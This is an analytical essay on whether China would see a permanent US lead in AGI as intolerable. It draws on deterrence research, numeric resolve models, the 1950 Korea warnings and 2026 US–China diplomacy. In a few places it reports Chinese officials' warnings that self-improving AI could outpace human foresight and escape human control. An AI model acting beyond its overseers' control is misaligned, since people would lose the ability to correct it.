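Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a messy, changing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. His CNAS colleague Ruby Scanlon has described the government as "really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning the spread of AI through the economy. One would expect this from a government that thinks power will come from using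 AI widely.

The clearest official reference to the mechanism behind a runaway lead is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

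Chinese standards officials accept that AI may speed up its own development. But the danger they see in this is that humans could lose control of AI, whereas the argument for the trailing power's resolve depends on their fearing American control. Their principles also make promoting AI innovation the first priority. The document may not reveal everything Chinese leaders think, particularly since the committee also published it in English, which the columnist in Mint takes as a sign that it was aimed at Western readers.

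The previous year's version gives a similar impression. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Wang, a Chinese researcher, told China Daily (2025) that the document's higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. National security could include fear of foreign domination, but it could also include many other concerns.

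Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats that would make it easier to collect sensitive information. A foreign power could exploit both dangers, and the Communist Party might regard either as a threat to its rule. But neither amounts to an expectation that the United States will soon be impossible to resist, even though China's security services might be expected to worry most about American power.

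Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies are debating. According to Mint, he said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. He was admitting that China is behind, but he suggested that faster work would close the gap. Huawei sells AI chips, so he has a commercial reason to want developers to hurry.

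Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. If Chinese leaders know how far this work has come, they have another reason to expect any American lead to be short. They would also have better evidence than most governments of how much self-improvement can achieve, and could become alarmed sooner if it worked well.

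Some Chinese military writing is closer to what the trailing power's case requires. Patell and Guest quote Xiao's research on the reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that became better than any human at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's achievement with American state power, so they would probably not be reassured if a private company built the first superintelligence with little US government involvement. Still, people can see AI as a source of American power without thinking that China could never match it.

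In public, China's foreign ministry presents AI as a shared problem. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). Chinese state media accuse American companies of trying to preserve US dominance, but that does not imply that the US could keep it.

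These statements suggest that Beijing considers AI important and somewhat dangerous, and believes it can still catch up. They do not amount to a Chinese endorsement or rejection of MAIM. On the figures above, Beijing would probably value second place today at closer to −15 than −80. But in the base case, a 21% chance of permanent subordination would be enough to make its critical risk equal to Washington's, and Chinese leaders could believe the chance is that high without ever saying so in public.

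### Signs that Beijing had changed its mind

The best evidence that Beijing had come to see second place as permanent would be a step it was unlikely to take if it still expected to catch up. Washington could learn little from a speedup in AI research, because a confident China would do that as well. Stronger evidence would be the government taking chips away from companies that were spreading AI through the economy and giving them to a single AGI project. Beijing now encourages companies to adopt AI, and it would be accepting slower adoption to avoid coming second in research.

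A ban on openly releasing the best Chinese models would also be some evidence that Beijing thinks second place would be permanent. A government that thought a few months of progress could decide its future would be unlikely to let its companies give that progress away. Officials might have other reasons for a ban, such as fear of misuse by criminals, so their explanation would matter. It would be more direct evidence if senior leaders or contributors to authoritative military journals began to write that an American lead in AGI would be irreversible, especially for a domestic audience.

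Military preparations would be harder to interpret. Beijing might make its nuclear forces able to retaliate without orders from the capital, in case AI-enabled cyberattacks cut the connection. But China is already enlarging its nuclear arsenal rapidly and has many reasons unrelated to AI to protect it. US agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure. That access could help China sabotage an AI project, but it would be equally useful in a war over Taiwan.

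The most convincing sign that Beijing expects to stay behind might be an offer to make real sacrifices. If Beijing proposed to let foreign inspectors into its leading AI projects in return for limits on American ones, it would be giving up secrets and some of its own progress to avoid a race it expected to lose. The channel for reporting AI incidents that came out of the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 is weaker evidence, because China gives up very little by agreeing to it and a government would have good reason to want one whether or not it expected to catch up.

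## Whether the side with more at stake has prevailed in past confrontations

Even if Beijing came to see second place as permanent, its larger stakes would help only if the side with more at stake usually gets its way. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in nuclear crises, threats to protect third countries, and wars between strong and weak states, with mixed results. Nobody can observe stakes directly, and governments consider them before starting a crisis, so the crises that happen are an unrepresentative sample.

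### Nuclear crises

In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), Richard Betts examined about a dozen Cold War episodes in which leaders hinted at using nuclear weapons, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the American commitment to defend the Persian Gulf in 1980. He compared the two main explanations of how such crises end, which are that the balance of power favors the side with the better nuclear position and that the balance of interests favors the side that cares more. Betts thought that neither explained the record well on its own. American presidents made threats even when they doubted that a larger arsenal would spare their country terrible damage, and both sides in a crisis could sincerely believe that they had the greater interests at stake.

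The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of having more at stake from the effect of being stronger. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. It arguably also had more at stake, since Cuba is only about 90 miles from Florida. Moscow withdrew its missiles, as theories based on either factor would predict. But it also got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the size of the American victory is also debatable.

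Betts had to judge each side's stakes from the historical record, which is an obvious weakness in his method. Anyone who knows which side backed down can easily conclude that that side cared less.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, statistically analyzed 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He attributes this to resolve, arguing that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one.

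In the base case, that means changing the value of a clash. Suppose the larger American arsenal made a clash worth −60 to Washington and −140 to Beijing, instead of −100 to both. Washington's critical risk would rise from 0.29 to 0.40 (40/100), and Beijing's would fall from 0.80 to 0.57 (80/140). The gap would narrow considerably but not close, so Kroenig could be right about superiority and the side with larger stakes could still be more resolute.

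Kroenig's data are less helpful on stakes themselves, because he used distance as a stand-in, assuming that a state has more at stake in a crisis close to home. That works for Cuba but badly for West Berlin, which was far from the United States but mattered enormously to American leaders, who had told their European allies that they would defend it. A weak result for stakes might therefore only mean that distance measures them poorly. The 52 observations also contain less information than 52 independent ones would, because Kroenig entered each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and one side's victory usually implies the other's defeat.

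*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, also examines whether a larger arsenal gives a state greater resolve. As the title indicates, it emphasizes whether a state's weapons would survive an attack. If the paper is right, Beijing would not need to match the American arsenal to exploit its larger stakes, but it would need confidence that enough of its own weapons would survive.

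Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion from Kroenig's. Their *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the threatener could seize what it wants or punish the target without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

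Sechser and Fuhrmann write mainly about weapons, but their point about punishment that does little harm to the state carrying it out is about stakes. States rarely demand anything from each other that is worth using a nuclear weapon for, and the targets know it. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence for good might be an exception, and an average across two hundred mostly lesser disputes is weak evidence of how its threats would fare.

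Sabotage also fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions better than nuclear blackmail does. A state that disables a data centre takes away the thing in dispute, at least for a while, much as an army does by occupying disputed land. If Beijing could do this without much harm to itself, its threat would meet both conditions. An American threat to respond with nuclear weapons would meet neither, but it would be a deterrent threat, and Sechser and Fuhrmann do not claim that nuclear weapons fail to deter.

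The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Kroenig counted only crises between nuclear powers, in which a state could prevail by keeping what it had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands for change, many of which involved no nuclear state. A large arsenal might help a government stand firm without helping it extract concessions. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crises because different nuclear crises follow different logics. The paper argues that results depend on which cases researchers include and how they code them. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser think that both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions about nuclear compellence, mainly because most studies do not deal adequately with strategic selection.

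### How selection can hide the effect of stakes

Selection makes it hard to learn from past crises how stakes affect outcomes. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, starts from the fact that a state can often see its opponent's stakes before it decides whether to challenge. If those stakes are obviously high, only a very determined state will challenge. If they are doubtful, opportunists will also challenge, hoping for an easy gain, and will retreat when they meet resistance.

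In a hypothetical case, two defending states each face 100 possible challengers. Each challenger will act only if it thinks the chance of a clash is below its own "critical risk", and these critical risks are spread evenly from 1% to 100%. The first defender obviously has a lot at stake, so challengers initially put the chance that it will fight at 70%. The second defender's stakes are doubtful, so they put the chance at 20%. When challenged, each defender issues a firm counter-threat. Challengers learn little about the first defender, which they already expected to fight, but a good deal about the second.

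| | Obvious stakes | Doubtful stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fight, as challengers first see it | 70% | 20% |
| Challenges | 30 | 80 |
| Chance of a fight, as they see it after the counter-threat | 80% | 60% |
| Challengers that press on | 20 | 40 |
| Counter-threats that work | 10 of 30 (33%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The defender with obvious stakes is much safer, since 20 of the 100 possible challengers act against it, compared with 40 for the other defender. But a dataset of crises omits the 70 states that never challenged the first defender. In the crises it includes, the first defender's threats work only a third of the time and the other's work half the time, so having more at stake appears to make threats less effective. If the first defender's counter-threat had raised the estimate to 85% instead of 80%, both success rates would have been 50%, and stakes would have appeared to make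 no difference.

Strategists distinguish general deterrence, which discourages states from issuing a challenge at all, from immediate deterrence, which discourages states that have already issued one from following through. Visibly high stakes should strengthen general deterrence but be correlated with failures of immediate deterrence.

Fearon tested this on 58 cases since 1885 that the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In each case one state, the challenger, threatened another, and a third, the defender, responded with a threat of its own. Huth had tried six measures of what the two sides had at stake, including alliances, trade, and whether the challenger bordered the threatened state. He could not reliably distinguish any of their effects from zero.

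Fearon checked whether such measures captured the defender's stakes. If they did, they should predict whether the defender fought in the 24 cases where its threat failed. On his theory, they should also be associated with the failure of the threat itself. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Measure of the defender's stakes | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 cases) | Correlation with its threat working (58 cases) |
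|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the threatened state | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Shares a border with it, or nearly | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade with it | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied to it | −0.20 | 0.14 |

Three of the four correlations change sign, and the effect of trade falls almost to nothing. Puzzlingly, defenders were less likely to fight for states they had armed. Fearon suggests that governments sometimes send weapons as an easy substitute for a commitment they do not want to honour. Some of these correlations are small enough to have arisen by chance, especially with only 24 cases, and Fearon acknowledges this shortage of data. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the simple view that obvious stakes make a threat work in a crisis.

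Defenders did better when they matched the challenger's military moves during a crisis and combined firmness with some diplomatic flexibility. Fearon argues that this behaviour helped because it gave challengers information they had not already taken into account when they chose to start the crisis.

Selection may also explain part of nuclear powers' success. Among Fearon's postwar cases, threats worked in 12 of 15 when the defender had nuclear weapons and in only 2 of 9 when it did not. But, drawing on Betts, he finds at most two cases, Berlin in 1948 and the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55, where a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to back off. In most of the other nuclear cases, challengers had probed distant places that the nuclear power might not have cared about. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine non-nuclear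 defenders. Selection may also affect Kroenig's finding, since a superior state may win more often partly because its rivals avoid the issues it cares about most.

Estimates of how often deterrence works depend heavily on which cases are counted. Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in their 58 cases, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who favour psychological explanations of crises, accepted only 10 of those cases as genuine tests and found at most two successes among them. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that selection can account for both results. Lebow and Stein excluded many cases in which one side or the other did not seem serious. The remaining cases were confrontations in which the challenger expected resistance and went ahead anyway, and even a credible threat tends to fail against such a challenger.

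For AI, this implies that Beijing's stakes might do more to prevent a race than to stop one already under way. If American leaders raced despite fully understanding how much China feared subordination, they would resemble the 30 challengers that were not deterred by a 70% chance of a fight, and telling them again would achieve little. But American companies began training powerful models mostly for commercial reasons, and Washington never made a considered decision to accept the risk of Chinese sabotage. The selection in Fearon's theory may therefore not have happened yet. If so, Beijing's stakes could still be new information to Washington, and new information of that kind did help defenders in the 58 cases.

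The same reasoning applies to the leader's threat. If China attacked an American project after Washington had clearly promised to retaliate, it would probably be hard to deter from attacking again.

In another 1994 article, Fearon makes the stronger claim that relative interests everyone can observe have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. He models a crisis as a public contest in which leaders who back down suffer audience costs, meaning political damage at home, and these costs rise as the confrontation goes on. In this model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down. This would favour Washington in a public confrontation and give Beijing a reason to apply pressure privately. But the advantage depends on American voters caring whether their president keeps an AI lead, and Delaney doubts that they care much. Chinese leaders could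 also face angry nationalists if they openly gave in.

### Wars between unequal states

The best-known evidence that the side with more at stake can defeat a stronger opponent comes from wars that strong states lost. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) addresses cases such as Vietnam and Algeria, where the weaker side was fighting for its survival or independence and could ask its people for almost any sacrifice. The stronger side faced no threat of invasion, so its government had to weigh the war against its other goals. As the costs mounted, opposition at home grew until the government gave up. The insurgents could therefore win without defeating the army in the field, by fighting for longer than the other side's voters would tolerate.

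Mack's argument closely resembles the case for the trailing power, but his evidence is weak because he was explaining strong states' defeats. Testing whether the side with more at stake usually wins also requires counting the wars in which a weak state fought for its survival and lost.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examines 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The strong side won about 71% of them. If the weak side usually had more at stake, as Mack's argument implies, then having more at stake was usually not enough to win. It may still have helped, since 29% is a high win rate against opponents at least five times as strong.

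Arreguín-Toft also found that weak states had won steadily more often over time, and that since 1950 they had won more often than not. Mack's explanation does not account for this trend, because small states presumably cared as much about survival in 1850. Strong states also do not always see small wars as minor. American governments fought in Vietnam for years partly because they thought defeat there would encourage communists elsewhere.

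He preferred to explain the outcomes by strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, as when two regular armies met in battle, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, as when a regular army faced guerrillas, the weak side won 63% of the time. The main difficulty is that a side's choice of strategy may partly reflect its stakes. A guerrilla war exposes the population to years of reprisals, so the people most likely to choose one are those who care a great deal about the outcome. Strategy and resolve are therefore hard to separate in his data, just as power and interests are in the Cuban crisis.

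Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) considers what the strong side wants, which both accounts neglect. She studied 122 wars and interventions by major powers since 1945 and placed their aims on a scale, from those an army can achieve by force alone, such as taking territory or removing a government, to those that require the opponent to change its behaviour. Strong states did much worse with the second kind. A state can estimate fairly easily beforehand what its army can destroy and occupy, but it is harder to estimate how much suffering an opponent will accept before complying, and strong states often underestimated this.

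In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in about six weeks, without needing Saddam Hussein's agreement. In Vietnam, by contrast, Washington wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South. American aircraft could destroy bridges and factories, but only Hanoi could decide to stop, and it had a great deal to lose by doing so.

Sullivan's results depend on judging what a government's aims were, but governments have reasons to disguise their aims and may change them during a war. In Korea in 1950, the United States went from defending the South to trying to unify the country. Governments also choose their aims with some idea of what they can achieve, so the wars in her data are a selected sample too. Still, her distinction is probably the most useful result in this literature for thinking about AI, because it indicates when the balance of resolve should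 matter. If a side can get what it wants by force alone, its opponent's willingness to suffer makes little difference.

Each of the two AI threats includes one aim that a side could achieve without the other's consent and another that might depend on the other's decisions. Beijing could damage a training run or a data centre without American consent, but to keep the project stopped it would need either Washington's agreement or repeated attacks. Washington can build superintelligence without Chinese consent as long as its facilities survive. To protect them, it would need either to dissuade Beijing from attacking or to have defences good enough to defeat an attack.

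Using force repeatedly can turn back into a contest of resolve. Suppose each successful act of sabotage delays the leader by six months and carries a 10% chance of starting a war. Beijing would need six attacks to hold the project back for three years, and the chance that at least one of them led to war would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. That is well below Beijing's critical risk of 80% in the base case and well above Washington's 29%. The 10% risk from a single attack is below both, so if one attack were enough, each side could tolerate the danger. The outcome would then depend on how well the attack worked, but it would depend much more on which government tolerated the accumulating risk if Beijing had to keep attacking.

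### How much carries over to AI

None of the usual measures of stakes fits a dispute about AI. Researchers have used borders, distance, alliances and trade because data on them is available, and even these predict only loosely whether a state will fight. Distance, for example, is the same between Beijing and an American data centre whether the centre runs a shopping assistant or the first superintelligence. The stakes depend on what the two governments expect the finished system to do, and no data set from past crises contains anything comparable.

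Past crises offer little guidance to an AI confrontation, because a single test result could change both sides' view of the stakes at once. In 1961 American and Soviet leaders disagreed about who should control Berlin but understood what they were contesting, whereas in an AI crisis neither side would be sure what it was fighting over. If a test showed that a new system was much less powerful than people had feared, both sides' critical risks (the highest risk of disaster each would accept rather than back down) would fall sharply.

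Chinese sabotage would also differ from most past cases because it would hit the United States itself. All 58 of Huth and Russett's cases concern a defender protecting another state, and most of the famous nuclear crises were about third countries too. The record therefore probably understates how believable an American threat to respond would be, at least if the attack were large and open. It probably also understates the trailing power's stakes, because few of the states in those crises thought that losing would end their independence.

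The unequal wars are also a limited guide because China is far too strong to count as the weak side by Arreguín-Toft's fivefold standard. Beijing would therefore not have to rely on endurance alone.

Another difference is who gains from delay. Insurgents in the wars Mack studied gained from it because each year made the war less popular in the stronger country. In an AI race, the leader gains from any delay that does not also stop its research. North Vietnam had years to wait for American voters to tire of the war. If automated research gave the United States a decisive advantage within six months, China would not have that long, and its willingness to endure more than the United States would matter only if sabotage had first slowed the American project.

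## How each side judges what the other has at stake

Greater endurance helps a government in bargaining only if its opponent knows about it. Beijing might fear permanent subordination more than almost anything else, but Washington would still press on if it thought Beijing was content to catch up later.

Suppose that if Washington presses on, the chance of a clash is 60% if Beijing is frightened and 10% if it is confident. In the base case, Washington tolerates a risk of up to 29%. It therefore stops only if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that Beijing is frightened, since 0.37 × 60% + 0.63 × 10% is about 29%. If Washington puts that chance at 20% and Beijing is in fact frightened, Washington presses on and runs a 60% risk of a clash, about twice what it would knowingly accept.

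### The clues people use

An observer can judge another government's stakes by asking what that government would plausibly lose and what it could do about that loss, and by examining how it behaved in earlier disputes, what it says, and what it gives up to show that it is serious.

Words are the weakest of these clues. Suppose Washington starts with that 20% estimate, and that a frightened Beijing would issue a public warning 90% of the time. A confident Beijing might do so 60% of the time, because warnings are easy to issue and sometimes work. A warning should then raise Washington's estimate only to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 27%, and Washington would still press on. If Beijing instead took a step so damaging to its own interests that a confident government would take it only 10% of the time, but a frightened one still 90% of the time, the estimate would rise to 69%.

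Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, tested which clues people use to judge resolve. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomises the features in each description to measure each feature's average effect on people's judgements. American respondents assessed a crisis between an unnamed Country A and Country B, which varied in their capabilities, stakes, past conduct and the signals they had sent. In real crises these features tend to occur together (a strong state often also has a record of standing firm), and randomising them helps separate their effects.

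Kertzer and colleagues found that ordinary citizens are "intuitive deterrence theorists" who pay a lot of attention to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. This gives some support to the view that Washington will take Beijing's stakes seriously, but the experiment told respondents what each country had at stake, whereas in a dispute over AI people disagree about what the stakes are.

Respondents also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, and a separate group of elite decision-makers agreed. Fearon's model of audience costs implies the opposite, because democratic leaders should face greater political penalties at home for backing down. If Chinese officials share the respondents' view, they may underestimate Washington's resolve.

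A more recent survey asked about China by name. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, analysed answers that 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries gave in 2022. Respondents imagined an accidental and deadly collision between their own country's ship and a Chinese one (or, in India and Kazakhstan, a clash between border patrols). China demands the right to arrest their commander and privately threatens economic punishment and force. Respondents then estimated how likely China was to do three things:

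| Average estimate among respondents who | Use force | Punish economically | Back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| felt cold towards China | 68.1% | 66.8% | 41.1% |
| felt neutral | 60.5% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| felt warm | 61.3% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| thought China's military strong | 65.5% | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| did not think it strong | 59.8% | 58.5% | 50.0% |

Feelings towards China predicted these judgements about as well as beliefs about its power did. Stakes had a smaller effect. After adjusting for other factors, people in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, which claim no territory or resources in the disputed waters, put the chance that China would use force 3.7 points higher than people elsewhere did, and the chance that it would use economic punishment 4.1 points higher. They were no more likely to think China would refuse to back down. Only three countries in the comparison had no claims,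 so something else about them could explain the difference.

China's past conduct affected perceptions of its resolve less than deterrence theorists might expect. Respondents in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, against which China has used force or seized territory, did not rate its military resolve any higher than respondents elsewhere did. An alliance with the United States did not reassure people that China would hold back, either.

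The survey cannot show whether people see China as resolute because they dislike it or dislike it because they see it as resolute. Chubb and colleagues point out that the practical problem is similar either way, because the people convinced by a show of resolve tend to be those least willing to compromise. In an AI crisis, the American officials most likely to believe a sabotage threat might be hawks who would respond by hardening data centres and speeding up AI development, while officials more open to a pause might doubt that Beijing would act.

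These are mostly studies of ordinary citizens. Governments may judge more carefully, but there are reasons to doubt that they always do. *Shooting From the Hip* argues that deterrence is typically a product of "gut and feel" rather than strategic calculation. Cabinets and politburos are also groups, and Chubb and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wayne and others which found that groups tend to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals do.

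### What leaders have done in practice

Daryl Press studied leaders' deliberations in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British assessments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev set a deadline over Berlin in 1958, let it pass, and did much the same in 1961. Press found that Western officials still took him seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. He concludes that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests rather than by its past conduct.

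Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how Britain assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and to whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons, so a leader and his own analysts could reach different conclusions about the same adversary.

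The two books disagree less than they appear to, because Press asks whether leaders expected an opponent to carry out a particular threat, while Yarhi-Milo asks how they judged its long-term intentions. An AI confrontation would involve both judgements. The United States would have to judge whether China can damage an American data centre and would accept the consequences, which is the kind of judgement Press studies. China would have to judge whether a dominant United States would leave it alone. The −80 in the base case depends on that second judgement, and if Yarhi-Milo is right, leaders will base it largely on personal impressions.

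### Why each side misreads the other

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described a common mistake. A government knows that its own aims are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival reacts with alarm, the government concludes that the rival must be aggressive, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. It then arms itself further, and the rival draws the same conclusion about it. Jervis called this the spiral model and contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and concessions encourage it. Both models can fit the same behaviour. An American official who sees the AI lead as a safeguard would probably read Chinese preparations for sabotage as aggression, although a frightened China would make the same preparations.

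Fearon's 1995 article adds that even governments that think clearly can misjudge each other's resolve. Besides the commitment problem, he describes a problem of private information. Each government knows its own resolve better than its opponent does, but cannot credibly report it because it would get a better deal by exaggerating. Beijing has reason to call second place intolerable and Washington has reason to call a pause suicidal, whether or not they believe it. Each knows the other has this incentive, so it discounts even the other's true statements.

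Governments sometimes gain by hiding their resolve. If Beijing were planning covert sabotage, showing its fear would prompt American laboratories to tighten security. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that it feels safe.

*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes how beliefs about resolve can reinforce one another. If Washington comes to think that Beijing is more resolved, Washington may become less willing to stand firm, and Beijing, expecting this, may become bolder still. A survey experiment in the paper found evidence of such reasoning among "quasi-elites", a group meant to resemble policymakers more than the general public does. A small change in one side's beliefs could therefore have a large effect on how both sides behave.

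### China's warnings in 1950

China's warnings to the United States in the autumn of 1950 are the best-known case of a trailing power failing to make a stronger opponent believe it. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and the United States, fighting under the UN flag, had come to the South's defence. President Truman had also sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which stopped Beijing from taking the island. In July China began assembling an army in Manchuria, near the Korean border. An American landing at Inchon on 15 September forced the North Koreans to retreat, and Washington had to decide whether to follow them across the 38th parallel and unify the country.

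Beijing's warnings grew more specific as the Americans advanced. In August Zhou Enlai, the premier, told the United Nations that China could not be indifferent to what happened in Korea. On 25 September the acting chief of staff, Nie Rongzhen, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would not sit back and let the Americans come up to its border. Zhou said in a public speech on 30 September that China would not tolerate the invasion of its neighbour. Shortly after midnight on 3 October he summoned Panikkar and told him that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but not if South Korean troops crossed alone. This clear threat reached Washington within a day.

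American officials had several reasons for discounting it:

- Washington had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so the message came through Panikkar, whom Truman and his advisers considered too sympathetic to the Communists.
- The UN General Assembly was about to vote on a resolution that would support unifying Korea, and the warning looked like an attempt to influence the vote.
- Zhou had spoken in private and could deny it later. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, remarked that if the Chinese wanted to join the "poker game" they would have to put more on the table.
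- China had not intervened in the summer, when American forces were trapped in a corner of the peninsula and its help might have won the war.
- China was poor and had only just finished a civil war. Acheson had said in September that intervention would be "sheer madness".

Officials also assumed Beijing knew that the United States had no designs on China, the error Jervis describes. Beijing saw that the United States had just put a fleet between China and Taiwan and that American forces were approaching China's main industrial region.

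American troops crossed the parallel in the second week of October. On 15 October General MacArthur told Truman there was very little chance of Chinese intervention, and that at most 50,000 to 60,000 men could cross the Yalu River. Chinese forces began crossing in strength four days later, moving at night and hiding by day. They attacked at the end of October and then broke contact, which encouraged MacArthur to think they were weak. He launched a final offensive on 24 November, and within days some 300,000 Chinese soldiers were driving his forces back down the peninsula.

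China's threat failed partly because it kept its preparations secret. A visible army on the Yalu would have been the credible signal that Acheson wanted, but it would also have given American aircraft a target and lost China the element of surprise. Beijing had to choose between deterring the Americans and ambushing them. A state planning sabotage would face the same choice, since proving that it could get into a laboratory's systems would probably lead to its being shut out.

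Historians still disagree about whether a more believable warning would have changed anything. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) presents China's intervention as a response to its warnings having failed. Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), which draws on Chinese sources, argues that Mao also had revolutionary aims at home and abroad and leaned towards fighting before American troops crossed the parallel. If Chen is right, Washington misjudged Beijing's stakes, but stopping at the parallel might not have kept China out.

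The inference from China's inaction in the summer is the one most likely to recur with AI. China had much less to fear in July 1950 than in October, and its tolerance of today's models is likewise weak evidence of how it would react to a project on the verge of superintelligence. An official could still conclude that Beijing doesn't mind very much, because American companies have trained ever more powerful models without suffering the kind of attack that MAIM predicts.

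### What each side said in September 2026

American leaders talked about the AI race in September 2026 as though second place would be a disaster. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson thought rushing into regulation would lose the race, which he called "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

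Taken literally, these statements support the view that Washington has as much to lose as Beijing. But all three men were arguing against domestic regulation, and fear of China is a convenient argument against it whatever they privately think a lead is worth, so a Chinese analyst would have to decide how much to discount their statements. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders also acquire reputations for resolve from their choices at home, so Beijing may learn something about Trump's resolve from his refusal to restrain American companies that it could not learn from his slogans.

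The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He said the lead would give them room to slow down safely. An American reader sees this as a defensive aim, but a Chinese official sees a proposal that everyone slow down while China stays behind. Amodei's wording supports both readings.

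According to Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". The Foreign Ministry replied to Amodei that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance, and The Straits Times reported that China had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering". Trump thought the people issuing those warnings were helping China. Each government therefore suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other, and this makes them distrust any proposal for one.

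Beijing did care about the danger itself. President Xi had warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control. Wang thought Washington cared about the danger too, but she said its main concern when dealing with China was technological competition. Beijing could be sincere about safety and still believe that American talk of safety was a cover for keeping the lead.

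The Trump administration may be adding to the confusion by now calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is the world leader in superintelligence. He means AI in general, but the word usually refers to the system that Beijing has most reason to fear.

### What came of the dialogue

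The two governments agreed at their Washington summit in late September to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match closely except for the name of the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing would say only that it respected the American wording. The name itself hardly matters, but the disagreement shows how easily a leader can leave a friendly meeting with an impression that the other side will not confirm.

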